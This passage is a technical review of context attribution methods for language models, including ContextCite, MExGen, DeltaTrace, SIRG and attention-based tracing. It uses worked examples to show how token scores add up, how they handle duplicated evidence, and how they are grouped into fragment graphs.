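HETA's scores are not linear in the target tokens' log-probabilities, although those log-probabilities add up exactly. *S* is a size, *I* compares whole distributions, and *M* is normalised separately at each position. The formula is therefore a definition of a span score, and applying HETA's three terms directly to the joint log-probability could give a different result. Since no term can be negative, a context token that made the span less likely also adds to the total. The definition may still be useful. Pramanik and colleagues used it for the Span-F1 test, where HETA averaged 0.81 over four models, against 0.63 for ReAGent.

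Even an exact sum shows only what made the whole span likely. To find where one sentence of an answer came from, a reader needs to sum over only that sentence's tokens.

### What summed logits explain

LRP4RAG starts relevance propagation from raw logits instead of log-probabilities. The LRP rules are linear in the relevance they pass down, so adding the resulting rows gives exactly the attribution of the summed logits. That sum is a different quantity from the log-probability of the answer, because the log-probability of token *y* also depends on the logits *z* of every other vocabulary item *w*:

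$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_w e^{z_w}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has two words, each with a logit of 2 and so a probability of 0.5. Adding a passage to the context raises the chosen word's logit to 3 and its competitor's to 5. The chosen word's logit rises by 1, but its probability falls to 0.12 and its log-probability falls by 1.43. Judged by the logit, the passage appears to support the word, although it made the word less likely.

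In DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues include the missing term by writing the change in log-probability as the change in the chosen logit minus a weighted average of the changes in all logits. In the example, their formula gives weights of 0.283 and 0.717, so the change in log-probability is 1 − (0.283 × 1 + 0.717 × 3), or about −1.43.

### Adding over source tokens

Conservation ensures that the token scores in each sentence add up to a sentence total, and that the sentence totals add up to the quantity being explained. But removing a sentence may not lower the output by that sentence's total, because the effect of removal depends on what else is in the context.

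Consider two sentences, A and B, and an output score of 1 when the model has enough information to answer a question and 0 when it does not. In one case, the question asks for the date of an event and both sentences give it, so either is enough. In the other, the question asks where a film's director was born. A names the director and B gives the director's birthplace, so both are necessary, assuming the model hasn't already learned either fact.

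| | Either suffices | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither sentence | 0 | 0 |
| Output with A only, or B only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two single effects | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share of each sentence | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The joint effect of the two sentences is 1 in both examples, but their leave-one-out scores add up to 0 for the duplicated date and 2 for the combination of facts. Shapley shares avoid both errors by averaging each sentence's contribution over the two orders in which the sentences could be added. If either sentence suffices, as with the duplicated date, the first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. If both are necessary, as with the combination of facts, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes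 1. Each sentence's average is 0.5 in both cases, so the shares add up to the joint effect.

Additive scores can't distinguish an answer that two duplicate sentences each support from an answer that combines a fact from each sentence. Any method that treats the two sentences alike and makes their scores add up to 1 must give each sentence 0.5 in both cases. If sentence A turns out to be wrong, the first answer still has support from B, but the second does not. The scores miss this difference because it lies in how the sentences interact.

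Pramanik and colleagues give a condition for additivity. They bound the gap between the summed scores and the effect of masking the whole context by

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} \lVert \Delta x_i\rVert\,\lVert H_{ij}\rVert\,\lVert \Delta x_j\rVert + O(\lVert \Delta X\rVert^3)$$

Here Δ*x<sub>i</sub>* is the change in token *i*'s embedding when it is unmasked, Δ*X* collects these changes for all tokens, and *H<sub>ij</sub>* contains the second derivatives that link tokens *i* and *j*. The bound is small only when tokens interact weakly, which they do not do in either two-sentence case. The bound also fits HETA's own scores poorly. If ten tokens each raise the log-probability by 1 independently, their joint effect is 10. But HETA's gate shares add up to 1, so its total is a weighted average over the ten tokens and does not grow with their number.

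### Removing whole sentences: ContextCite

One alternative to adding token scores is to remove whole fragments and measure what happens. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this with a surrogate model, a simple function that predicts how the language model's output changes when parts of the context are missing. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the context into sentences.
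2. Draw random versions of the context, leaving out each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. Run the language model on each version and record the probability *p* of the original response, converted to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
4. Fit a linear function that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, and use its weights as the sentences' scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If *k* of *d* sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as *k* log *d*. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

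With 32 runs, attribution takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, although the runs can take place in parallel. Leave-one-out requires a run for every sentence, or about 166 for an average article in TyDi QA, one of the test datasets. ContextCite can also reuse its runs to explain any statement in the response. To do this, it replaces the probability of the full response with the probability of that statement given the context, the question and the part of the response before it.

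The scores of separate statements do not add up exactly to the score of the full response, because log-odds are not additive over target tokens and LASSO is not linear in its target. The log-odds are close to the log-probability for long responses, where *p* is tiny, but the two differ widely for a short, nearly certain statement. At *p* = 0.99, for example, the log-probability is −0.01 and the log-odds are 4.6.

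Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summaries. They measured the drop in log-probability after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also used the linear datamodeling score, which bears directly on additivity. To compute it, they made random versions of the context with some sentences removed, added up the scores of the remaining sentences in each version, and compared the ranking of these totals with the ranking of the measured probabilities. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradient size and text similarity on both measures. Its high datamodeling scores suggest that sentences often combine roughly additively in these datasets.

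The evidence is weaker for words. On DROP, a set of questions that require reasoning over a passage, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods when it scored individual words, but its datamodeling scores were lower than for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do, or because a statement draws on more words than sentences.

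They also expect the linear function to fail when many sentences contain the same information. In both two-sentence cases, fitting a linear function to all four versions of the context, without LASSO's shrinkage, gives each sentence a weight of 0.5. When either sentence suffices, the function predicts 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 for contexts with zero, one and two sentences, but the true values are 0, 1 and 1.

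More duplicates make the problem worse. A duplicate affects the output only if all the others are absent, so with *m* duplicates each has a weight of 1/2<sup>*m*−1</sup>. Five duplicates get 0.06 each, for a total of 0.31, although removing all five lowers the output by 1. Their Shapley shares would be 0.2 each. On average, only one random version in 32 omits all five, so there is about a 36% chance that a set of 32 runs includes no such version and their effect is missed. This case is not unusual, because RAG systems often retrieve several passages that repeat a fact.

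A fact the model learned in training can also act as a duplicate of the sentence that states it. Removing the sentence may then change nothing, so it can score near zero even though it clearly supports the answer. This score is faithful, because the model could produce the answer without the sentence, but it may surprise a reader who expects a citation.

Users can check whether the linear function suits a particular answer by setting aside a few random versions of the context and comparing the function's predictions for them with the measured results. This takes only a few extra runs and tests the assumption a graph depends on when it adds up scores within a group.

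### Refining sentences into words: MExGen

ContextCite works at one level of detail at a time. MExGen (Monteiro Paes et al.) starts by scoring large units such as sentences, and splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. It then scores the mix of large and small units. For a context of 40 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on single words would take 800 runs. Scoring the 40 sentences, splitting the highest-scoring one into words, and then scoring those 20 words and the other 39 sentences takes 99 runs.

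MExGen can use three scoring methods whose cost grows in proportion to the number of units:

- Leave-one-out drops one unit at a time.
- C-LIME fits a linear function, as ContextCite does, but drops no more than two or three units at once and uses about five to ten runs per unit.
- L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by varying only a unit and its near neighbours.

All three explain the average log-probability of the response's tokens where the model provides it. For models that return only text, MExGen instead measures how similar each new output is to the original.

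Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP on eight combinations of model and dataset for summarization and question answering. They removed the highest-scoring units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change, so a larger area is better. All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven combinations. The widest gap was for Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, where MExGen scored 54.9 to 57.0 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. The exception was Flan-UL2 on news summaries, where MExGen scored about 32 and PartitionSHAP scored 33.2.

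MExGen also ranked units more faithfully than the models did themselves. On one dataset, DeepSeek-V3's own list of the units that had mattered most for its summaries scored 10.5, while MExGen scored 12.3 to 12.7. On the other, DeepSeek-V3's list scored 13.5 and MExGen scored 13.5 to 14.1.

Leave-one-out was only slightly worse than C-LIME and L-SHAP in most of these comparisons, which suggests that interactions between units had little effect on the results. Interactions could matter more in contexts with repeated facts, because a sentence that scores low at the coarse level may never be split. For the larger models, MExGen uses only leave-one-out to choose which sentences to split, and this gives each of two duplicate sentences a score of 0. The words that state the fact would then probably not be scored separately.

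*AttriBoT* (2024) also scores context in a hierarchy to reduce the computation that leave-one-out requires, and can use a smaller model to narrow down the sources. Both shortcuts approximate leave-one-out scores, so they do not solve the problem of duplicates.

### Dividing a measured change: DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace uses token scores but ties their total to a measured effect, the difference in the response's log-probability between the original run and the masked run. Liang and colleagues report this difference in nats, the units of natural logarithms, where one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

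An ordinary gradient cannot divide this difference exactly, because it describes only very small changes. Take the function *h* = *a*², with *a* going from 1 in the masked run to 3 in the original run. The output rises by 8, from 1 to 9. The derivative at 3 is 6, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in *a* predicts a rise of 12. DeltaTrace uses the secant slope instead, the slope of the straight line between the two measured points:

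$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0} = \frac{9 - 1}{3 - 1} = 4$$

Multiplying 4 by 2 gives exactly 8. DeltaTrace works backwards through the network in this way, replacing the derivative at each step with a slope computed from the two runs. At the input, it multiplies each slope by the change in the token's embedding, and the resulting signed scores add up to the measured difference.

Products need an extra rule because both factors can change. Suppose an attention weight goes from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value it multiplies goes from 1 to 2. The product rises by 1.0, from 0.2 to 1.2. Changing the value alone would add 0.2, and changing the weight alone would add 0.4. The remaining 0.4 appears only when both change. DeltaTrace splits this remainder equally between them, so the value gets 0.4 in total and the weight gets 0.6.

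The method needs two forward runs and one backward pass, while ContextCite needs 32 runs. On 16 examples, the method took 11.4 seconds in total and FlashTrace took 12.2. FlashTrace sums the vectors of target tokens and can trace influence through earlier generated text. The table gives the RISE scores of both methods with Qwen3-8B; lower scores are better.

| Task | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|
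| Retrieve the values of 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Retrieve the values of 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Retrieve the values of 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Retrieve 2 values of one key | 0.069 | 0.060 |
| Retrieve 4 values of one key | 0.070 | 0.059 |
| Retrieve 8 values of one key | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Track variables, 2 steps | 0.132 | 0.100 |
| Track variables, 4 steps | 0.110 | 0.101 |
| Track variables, 6 steps | 0.122 | 0.111 |
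| Track variables, 10 steps | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| HotpotQA | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MATH | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace does better than FlashTrace on ten tasks, and by a wide margin on the reasoning tasks MATH and MoreHopQA. It does worse on all three multi-query tasks, where the prompt asks for the values of several keys. The gap is small for two keys, but DeltaTrace's score is 28% higher (worse) for four and 22% higher for eight. FlashTrace also does better on these three tasks with another model, Qwen3.5-9B, so the result is unlikely to be chance.

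On these tasks, however, DeltaTrace finds more of the sentences that contain the requested values. With two keys and Qwen3-8B, the top 10% of tokens by score include 67% of the marked evidence for DeltaTrace and 46% for FlashTrace. The marked sentences contain the right information by design, but the deletion test depends on how the model responds as the prompt gradually loses tokens. DeltaTrace's scores come from a single comparison between the full prompt and a fully masked one, so they may not accurately predict how the model responds to partly masked prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeltaTrace does better at retrieving several values of one key, which also involves several pieces of evidence.

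Additivity guarantees only that the scores of all the tokens sum to the measured change. A passage whose tokens total 2 nats has been assigned 2 nats of the joint effect, but masking that passage alone could change the log-probability by more than 2 nats, by less, or not at all. If the network computes the two-sentence cases with simple sums and products, DeltaTrace gives each sentence 0.5 in both cases, as Shapley values do.

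The shares also depend on the rule for splitting interactions. In the attention example, giving the whole interaction to the value would produce 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.4 and 0.6, with the same total. When three sentences are all necessary, the shares also depend on how the multiplications are grouped, as they did for LRP with 2 × 3 × 4. One sentence gets 0.5 and the other two get 0.25 each, whereas Shapley gives each sentence one third.

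If the reference run masks only one passage, the scores of that passage's tokens add up to the effect of masking it with the rest of the context in place. Each additional passage needs its own reference run and backward pass, and the totals for different passages no longer necessarily add up to the effect of masking them together.

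## How text is divided into fragments and which words are counted

A group's score depends on which tokens it contains. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), the sources may be the sentences, words or tokens of the context, and the target may be the whole response or any span of it. The model works only with tokens, so any larger unit is the analyst's choice. Building SIRG required choosing where each fragment starts and ends, and which words inside it to count.

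### Where one fragment ends

SIRG splits the context at line breaks and then into sentences, using spaCy, a library for analysing text. It splits the answer only at line breaks. This works well for lists such as the answer about sesame seeds, where each of the ten uses is on its own line and so becomes a fragment. But a paragraph without line breaks becomes a single fragment, however many claims it contains.

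Splitting an answer at line breaks can put supported and unsupported claims in the same fragment. In one hallucination that Hu and colleagues analyse, a user asks how to heat frozen scones, and the answer gives an oven temperature that appears in the retrieved passages. The next sentence, on the same line, says to put the scones on a tray lined with parchment paper, but the passages don't mention the paper.

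Long fragments also dilute the scores of their sources. Suppose a line makes three claims, each with four content words and its own source. Each word's attribution score is 0.60 for the source of its claim, 0 for the other two sources, and 0.25 for a sentence that introduces the topic. SIRG averages over the content words of the target fragment, so each source scores 0.20 and the introductory sentence scores 0.25. With one fragment per claim, each claim's source would score 0.60 and rank first.

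The graph also omits influence within a line, because a fragment has no edge to itself. If the first sentence of a paragraph contains an invented fact and the second contains a conclusion based on it, the graph can't show the connection.

Splitting answers into sentences would solve only some of these problems. One sentence in the answer about hair growth says to eat healthy fats "such as those found in nuts, seeds, and avocados" because they help the body process vitamins. The passages support the claim about vitamins but don't mention nuts, seeds or avocados. Sentence splitters also make mistakes, especially on text copied from web pages. One of the hair-growth passages contains "phase.ow to Improve Hair Growth", where a space and a letter are missing at the sentence boundary.

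In *Peering into the Mind of Language Models*, Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024) object that fixed chunks are arbitrary and lead to imprecise references. Their method finds a source for any span of the answer. SIRG's distinction between linking and substantive tokens also comes from this method.

### From copied text to substantive text

Phukan and colleagues observed that answers based on a document often consist of phrases copied word for word, joined by "glue text" that the model adds. To find the copied tokens, they run the document, question and answer through the model and compare its hidden states, the vectors that represent each token inside a layer. An answer token counts as copied if its vector is similar enough to that of any document token:

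$$\max_j \cos(h_i, h_j) > \theta$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the hidden state of the answer token, *h<sub>j</sub>* is that of a document token, and θ is a threshold. To trace a copied span, the method averages the hidden states of its tokens and finds the stretch of the document with the most similar average.

On QuoteSum, a set of answers that people wrote by combining exact quotations from several passages, the method identified copied tokens with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4. On Verifiability-Granular, which uses answers from commercial search engines, it scored 0.84 and GPT-4 scored 0.79. But the second result is weak evidence for the method. Its precision was 0.73 and its recall 0.99, and Phukan and colleagues note that the best setting amounts to marking every token as copied.

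For the larger models, the method found copied tokens best in early layers, where a token's vector still mostly reflects the word itself. The method may therefore be matching words more than detecting how the model used them.

SIRG keeps the division into two kinds of token but changes what it means. Hu and colleagues define linking tokens as non-substantive text that connects contextual information. Substantive tokens use the information in the context and carry the meaning of the answer. The two definitions classify some words differently:

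| Word in the answer | Phukan and colleagues | SIRG |
|---|---|---|
| "The" at the start of a copied phrase | Copied | Linking |
| "oven", repeated from a passage | Copied | Substantive |
| "parchment", absent from the passages | Glue | Unclear |

"Parchment" carries meaning but doesn't use the context, so it satisfies only half of SIRG's definition of a substantive token. Hu and colleagues resolve this by saying that the word is substantive to a human reader, but that the model may have generated it as linking text.

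### Which words pass the filter

In practice, SIRG relies on the human point of view. It uses spaCy and Stanza, another text-analysis library, to extract nouns, verbs, noun phrases, negation words and named entities. It then removes duplicates and matches the remaining items to the fragments that contain them. Only these words contribute to a fragment's attribution vector.

Hu and colleagues include verbs among the counted words when they describe the method, but not in the implementation details. This matters for an instruction such as "Avoid over-styling the hair", because "avoid" reverses the meaning but isn't a negation word. Linking tokens can also be counted when they are part of a noun phrase. SpaCy normally includes the article in a noun phrase, so "the" in "the 15 minute guideline" passes the filter unless a later step removes it.

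Other words may fail the filter even though the meaning depends on them. In these invented examples, the answer contradicts the context or drops a restriction, but the nouns and verbs stay the same:

| Context | Answer |
|---|---|
| Preheat the oven before adding the scones. | Preheat the oven after adding the scones. |
| Apply the cream only at night. | Apply the cream at night. |
| Close the valve unless the alarm sounds. | Close the valve if the alarm sounds. |

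The attribution vector of "after" or "if" would show what led the model to the wrong word, but the filter discards it. SIRG's classifier still receives the full text of each fragment and might detect the contradiction. But the graph would probably link the answer to the right sentence and give no sign of a problem.

Such words can contain a useful signal. One of the leading features of Lu and colleagues' hallucination detector for Llama 3 8B came from adpositions, such as "before" and "after". SIRG's published experiments vary the number of edges and the decision threshold but don't compare results with and without the filter, so the amounts of noise and signal it removes are unknown.

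### Do hallucinated words look like linking words?

Hu and colleagues hypothesize that faithfulness hallucinations arise when a model generates content the way it generates linking text. If so, a hallucinated word would get most of its score from recent output, whereas a supported word would also get a substantial score from the context.

The direct evidence consists of the heat maps of linking and substantive tokens, plus a few heat maps of hallucinated tokens from answers about tax returns and scones. The hallucinated tokens have scores similar to those of linking tokens, but all of these heat maps are only illustrations.

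The pattern also has other explanations. The scones heat map ends with "parchment paper". Once a model has written "parchment", it is likely to write "paper" next, whether or not the context mentions either word. Position matters too, because a word late in an answer has more generated text before it that can receive part of its score.

Some hallucinations should instead depend heavily on the context. If a passage gives two dates and the answer attaches the wrong one to an event, the date may depend heavily on the passage and still contradict it. A sentence that correctly sums up an answer may depend mostly on earlier output.

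Even the sesame-milk hallucination fits the hypothesis only in part. SIRG's graph links that fragment to passages 1 and 3 and to earlier output, which Hu and colleagues treat as a sign of hallucination because the answer cites passage 2. But passage 1 does mention making sesame milk, so the link to it is reasonable. The graph doesn't distinguish a wrong citation from an invented recipe.

A better test would compare hallucinated and supported words of the same part of speech at similar positions. RAGTruth's annotated answers could supply them. If the hypothesis is right, the hallucinated words should still get a smaller share of their score from the context.

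The filter is also hard to reconcile with the theory behind it. Hu and colleagues argue that a model's own division between linking and substantive tokens may differ from a human one, yet their filter follows human grammar. This is defensible for detecting hallucinations, because the filter picks out words that ought to depend on the context, and their scores show whether they did. It is harder to defend as a way of removing noise from a faithful graph, because the filter removes the wrong tokens if the model treats some prepositions as substantive and some nouns as linking.

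### Adding words to complete a claim

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, add the words needed to complete the target's claim rather than removing words from the target. Phukan and colleagues average hidden states, which blurs the differences between tokens, and Ding, Luo and colleagues replace this step.

The basic method gives each answer token *r<sub>i</sub>* a small set of evidence tokens *e(r<sub>i</sub>)*. These are the document tokens among the two prompt tokens with the highest attention weights, averaged over the attention heads of one middle layer. For a target span *t*, the method takes the union of these sets and adds up the scores *w*:

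$$e(t) = \bigcup_{r_i \in t} e(r_i), \qquad w(t, d_j) = \sum_{r_i \in t} w(r_i, d_j)$$

A document token *d<sub>j</sub>* stays in the evidence if at least one target token selected it, however long the target span is. The method then removes evidence tokens with no other evidence nearby, because models often give high attention to isolated punctuation marks.

The second step deals with a limitation of models that generate text from left to right. Suppose an answer says a company earned one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively. When the model generates "one", it has not yet generated "million dollars" or "in 2012". The attention weights for "one" may therefore miss the evidence for the complete claim.

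Ding and colleagues fill this gap with a dependency parse, a tree that connects each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. The procedure for "one" has four steps:

1. Go up the tree to the nearest verb, "earned".
2. Collect all the words below that verb, except punctuation.
3. Remove parallel parts that belong to another claim, here "two million dollars" and "2013".
4. Combine the evidence of the remaining words, which include "the company", "earned", "one million dollars" and "in 2012".

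Unlike SIRG's filter, this procedure keeps small words such as "before" and "only" when they depend on the verb. It also changes what the scores explain. The model hadn't yet written "in 2012" when it chose the word "one", so the evidence for "in 2012" can't have influenced that choice through the later phrase. The combined evidence therefore explains the claim that contains "one" rather than the model's choice of that word.

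Ding and colleagues tested the method in two ways. For accuracy, they checked whether it picked the passage, or for Verifiability-Granular the sentence, that people had marked as the source. For faithfulness, they removed the passage it picked and measured how far the log-probability of the target span fell. A larger drop is better. These are the results with Qwen2 7B:

| Method | Accuracy, QuoteSum | Accuracy, Verifiability-Granular | Drop, QuoteSum | Drop, Verifiability-Granular |
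|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | – | – | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Averaged hidden states | 80.4% | 67.1% | 5.85 | 3.47 |
| Union of attention evidence | 79.4% | 70.9% | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Union with parsing | 93.3% | 84.6% | 6.17 | 3.48 |
| Passage with the largest drop | – | – | 6.41 | 4.03 |

Parsing raises the accuracy of the union method by about 14 points on both datasets. Compared with averaged hidden states, the method is much better at finding the source that people marked (accuracy), but only slightly better at finding the passage the model depended on (faithfulness). The drop, which measures faithfulness, rises from 5.85 to 6.17 on QuoteSum and barely changes on Verifiability-Granular. With Llama 2 7B, it rises from 8.05 to 8.13 on QuoteSum and stays at 5.76 on Verifiability-Granular.

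The scores also work about as well when they come from a different model. For QuoteSum answers generated by Qwen2, Llama 2's attention weights lead to a drop of 6.18, compared with 6.17 for Qwen2's own. This helps when the answering model's internals are inaccessible. It also suggests that the method mainly finds the passage containing the information, which any competent model could do, and reveals little specific to the model that wrote the answer.

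Some of the accuracy gain depends on the baseline. For Llama 2, Ding and colleagues ran the hidden-state method with a middle layer and got 77.1% on QuoteSum and 64.5% on Verifiability-Granular. Phukan and colleagues had reported 87.5% and 77.3% using the best layer. Union with parsing reached 94.0% and 78.2%, which is less than one point above the published figure on Verifiability-Granular.

Ding and colleagues also ran a comparison that separates the effect of the union from that of the added words. Using hidden-state similarity instead of attention, they applied both the union and averaging to the expanded spans. The union was 10 to 20 points more accurate in all four combinations of model and dataset. Adding words lowered the accuracy of averaging by one to five points, because the extra words diluted the average. Without the added words, the two methods were much closer in accuracy.

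The parse may matter less than the added context. Extending the target to its whole sentence gave an accuracy of 92.5% on QuoteSum with Qwen2, close to the 93.3% with parsing. The gap was wider on Verifiability-Granular, at 79.9% against 84.6%. Sentences are therefore reasonable fragments for some answers, but a parse helps when a sentence makes several claims. SIRG could use a similar parse to divide long lines into claims before scoring them. The evidence comes mainly from English answers that copy their sources word for word, so it is less certain how well this would work for paraphrases.

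### Grouping by what happens inside the model

Units can also be internal components of the model. Circuit tracing, for example, maps a model's computation as a graph whose nodes can include single neurons or learned features, which are patterns of activity that researchers extract because they are often easier to interpret. A graph can contain hundreds of these nodes, so researchers group those with similar roles into "supernodes". In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One supernode represents Texas, which the prompt never mentions, and others promote the answer "Austin". A graph of text fragments can't show an intermediate step like this unless the model writes it down.

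Grouping the nodes of one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automate this with a language model. The model describes each feature from examples of text that activate it, forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and then merges or removes redundant or irrelevant groups. Its instructions discourage groups for punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the"), so this method also has a content filter.

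To assess the groups, Patel and colleagues asked a language model to pick which of ten features matched a group's description. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human-made groups and 81–83% for automatic groups of similar size. But the automatic method has an advantage in this test because it forms its groups from the same kind of feature descriptions that the test uses. When the test instead used the texts that activate the features, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

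A separate experiment on 100 questions like the one about Dallas gave evidence that the groups matter to the computation. The method found a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 of them. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it. The method worked less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps. It groups features by description alone, without using their positions in the model or the connections between them.

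Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by their connections instead. They compare which input tokens activate each neuron and which output tokens it promotes or suppresses. If the two similarities are *a* and *b*, the combined score is their harmonic mean, with negative values set to zero:

$$S = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. The lower score helps separate neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. Their effects would otherwise cancel within a group. With standard clustering methods, 10–23% of within-group pairs were opposing neurons of this kind. With ADAG's method, the share was 0.1% for 16 groups and zero for 64.

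There is still no agreed definition of a good group, so the choice of units is as open inside the model as it is in the text. Arora and colleagues say it is unclear in advance what properties a supernode should have, and they choose the number of groups by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares its groups only with random ones because the field has no standard baseline method.

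### Merging the graphs of single tokens

A circuit-tracing graph usually explains one output token, so explaining a whole response requires combining several graphs. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Risk and Refusal*, a study of how language models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. They built graphs for 20 responses from three small models, choosing responses that had scored poorly for attention to the person's distress.

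For each response, they explained up to ten distinctive content words, selected because they were common in that response but rare in the others. Each word's graph ranks its nodes from near 0 for the most influential to 1 for the least. Goel and colleagues then merged the graphs by averaging each node's rank over the *K* explained words:

$$\bar r(v) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t} r_t(v)$$

A node that is missing from a word's graph gets a rank of 1, so averaging favours nodes that recur. With ten words, a node ranked 0.5 in every graph averages 0.5. A node ranked 0.05 for one word and missing from the other nine averages 0.905, even though it was crucial to that word. Only nodes with an average of 0.55 or less go on to the grouping step, so the second node would drop out. Averaging token scores over a whole answer causes the same loss.

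Goel and colleagues used Patel and colleagues' method to group the remaining features, but kept groups for negation, tense, tone and the structure of the conversation, which might matter in a supportive reply. To compare responses, they took the 100 most important features from each response, assigned them to a shared list of concepts for each model, and summed the signed weights of the edges between concepts.

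In the graph for Gemma-2-2B, the most prominent hub consisted of grammatical and connective tokens, even though all the words being explained were content words. In the graph based on Qwen's responses, the link from concepts of risk to concepts of support had a weight of −0.24, which Goel and colleagues interpret as a weak link. But the weight is a sum of positive and negative values, so it could also be small because stronger effects cancelled out.

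The graph for Qwen is also limited because Goel and colleagues had to use a related model to explain the responses, as no suitable learned features existed for the model that wrote them. The word being explained was the analysed model's first choice in 118 of 165 graphs across all three models, but in only 38 of 70 for Qwen.

Goel and colleagues call their graphs descriptive, not causal. The graphs show which concepts recur and how much attribution they carry, but not whether those concepts produced the responses. To test this, the researchers propose comparing the graphs of similar responses in which a model either engages with the person or refuses, then changing the activity of the concepts that differ.

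## From a token matrix to a graph of fragments

Dividing the text into fragments also divides the attribution matrix into rectangular blocks, one for each pair of fragments. A block's rows are the tokens of the target fragment, and its columns are the tokens of the source fragment. To build a graph, we have to reduce each block to one number and then decide which numbers are large enough to count as edges.

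### How SIRG builds its graph

Hu and colleagues combine the rows of each block by averaging and the columns by taking the maximum:

1. Select the target fragment's content words and phrases, using the word filter. If an item has several tokens, average their attribution vectors.
2. Average the vectors of all these items. This gives one vector for the target fragment, with a score for every earlier token.
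3. For each source fragment, take the highest score that this vector gives to any of its tokens.
4. Set the score to zero if the source is the target itself or comes after it.
5. Normalise the scores and keep the highest ones as edges from source to target.

Steps 1 to 4 correspond to this formula:

$$W_{ij} = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\max_{w \in s_j}\Big(\frac{1}{|E_i|}\sum_{e \in E_i} r_{e,w}\Big) & \text{if } s_j \text{ comes before } s_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

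Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the target fragment, *s<sub>j</sub>* is the source fragment, *E<sub>i</sub>* is the set of content items in the target, and *r<sub>e,w</sub>* is the score of the earlier token *w* for item *e*. The table of fragment scores *W* has one row per answer fragment and one column per context or answer fragment. If an answer of 300 tokens has 10 fragments and its context of 2,000 tokens has 100, about 645,000 token scores become 1,045 fragment scores.

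The paper's text and formula differ on step 3. In the text, the maximum covers only the source's content words, but in the formula it covers all the source's tokens. Suppose the highest score among a sentence's content words is 0.05, and the line break after the sentence gets a background score of 0.15 from every target word. The sentence then scores 0.05 by the text and 0.15 by the formula. Averaging over the target's words in step 2 doesn't remove this background, because it is the same for every word.

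The average in step 2 can also count a word more than once. The filter collects both nouns and noun phrases, so "oven" and "preheated oven" can be separate items in the same set, and the word "oven" then contributes to both.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters too. Suppose a target has four content words copied from one passage sentence, and each has an attribution of 0.60 to its counterpart and zero to that sentence's other words. Averaging over the target words first leaves 0.15 on each counterpart, so the sentence scores 0.15. Another sentence with one general topic word that gets 0.20 from every target word scores 0.20 and ranks higher. Taking the maximum for each target word before averaging would give the copied sentence 0.60 and the other 0.20. SIRG's order thus favours a source with one word that matters to the whole target over a source from which the target was copied word by word.

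Taking the maximum also hides negative scores. If one word in a passage scores −0.60 and the rest score 0.01, the passage gets 0.01, the same as an irrelevant one. The graph therefore can't show that a passage made the target less likely.

### Mean, sum or maximum

Hu and colleagues take the maximum over the source because a target often depends on only a few meaningful tokens in the earlier text. Averaging over a long source would dilute those tokens' scores. The table compares this rule with others for three invented fragments. Fragment A has one token with a score of 0.60 and 19 with scores of 0.01, B has four tokens with scores of 0.05, and C has 100 tokens with scores of 0.01.

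| Rule | A (20 tokens) | B (4 tokens) | C (100 tokens) | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | B |
| Sum | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.00 | C |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 | A |
| Mean of the three highest scores | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.01 | A |
| Sum divided by the square root of the length | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | A |

The maximum ranks A first, because one of A's tokens scores 12 times as high as any token outside A. The sum ranks C first, and it has a justification that the maximum lacks. If the base attribution method conserves its total, C's sum of 1.00 is the part of the output that the method assigned to C, and it is larger than A's part. Whether C should rank first depends on whether its 100 small scores reflect real influence or a uniform background, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Because SIRG uses the maximum, its fragment scores no longer add up to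 the quantity that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains.

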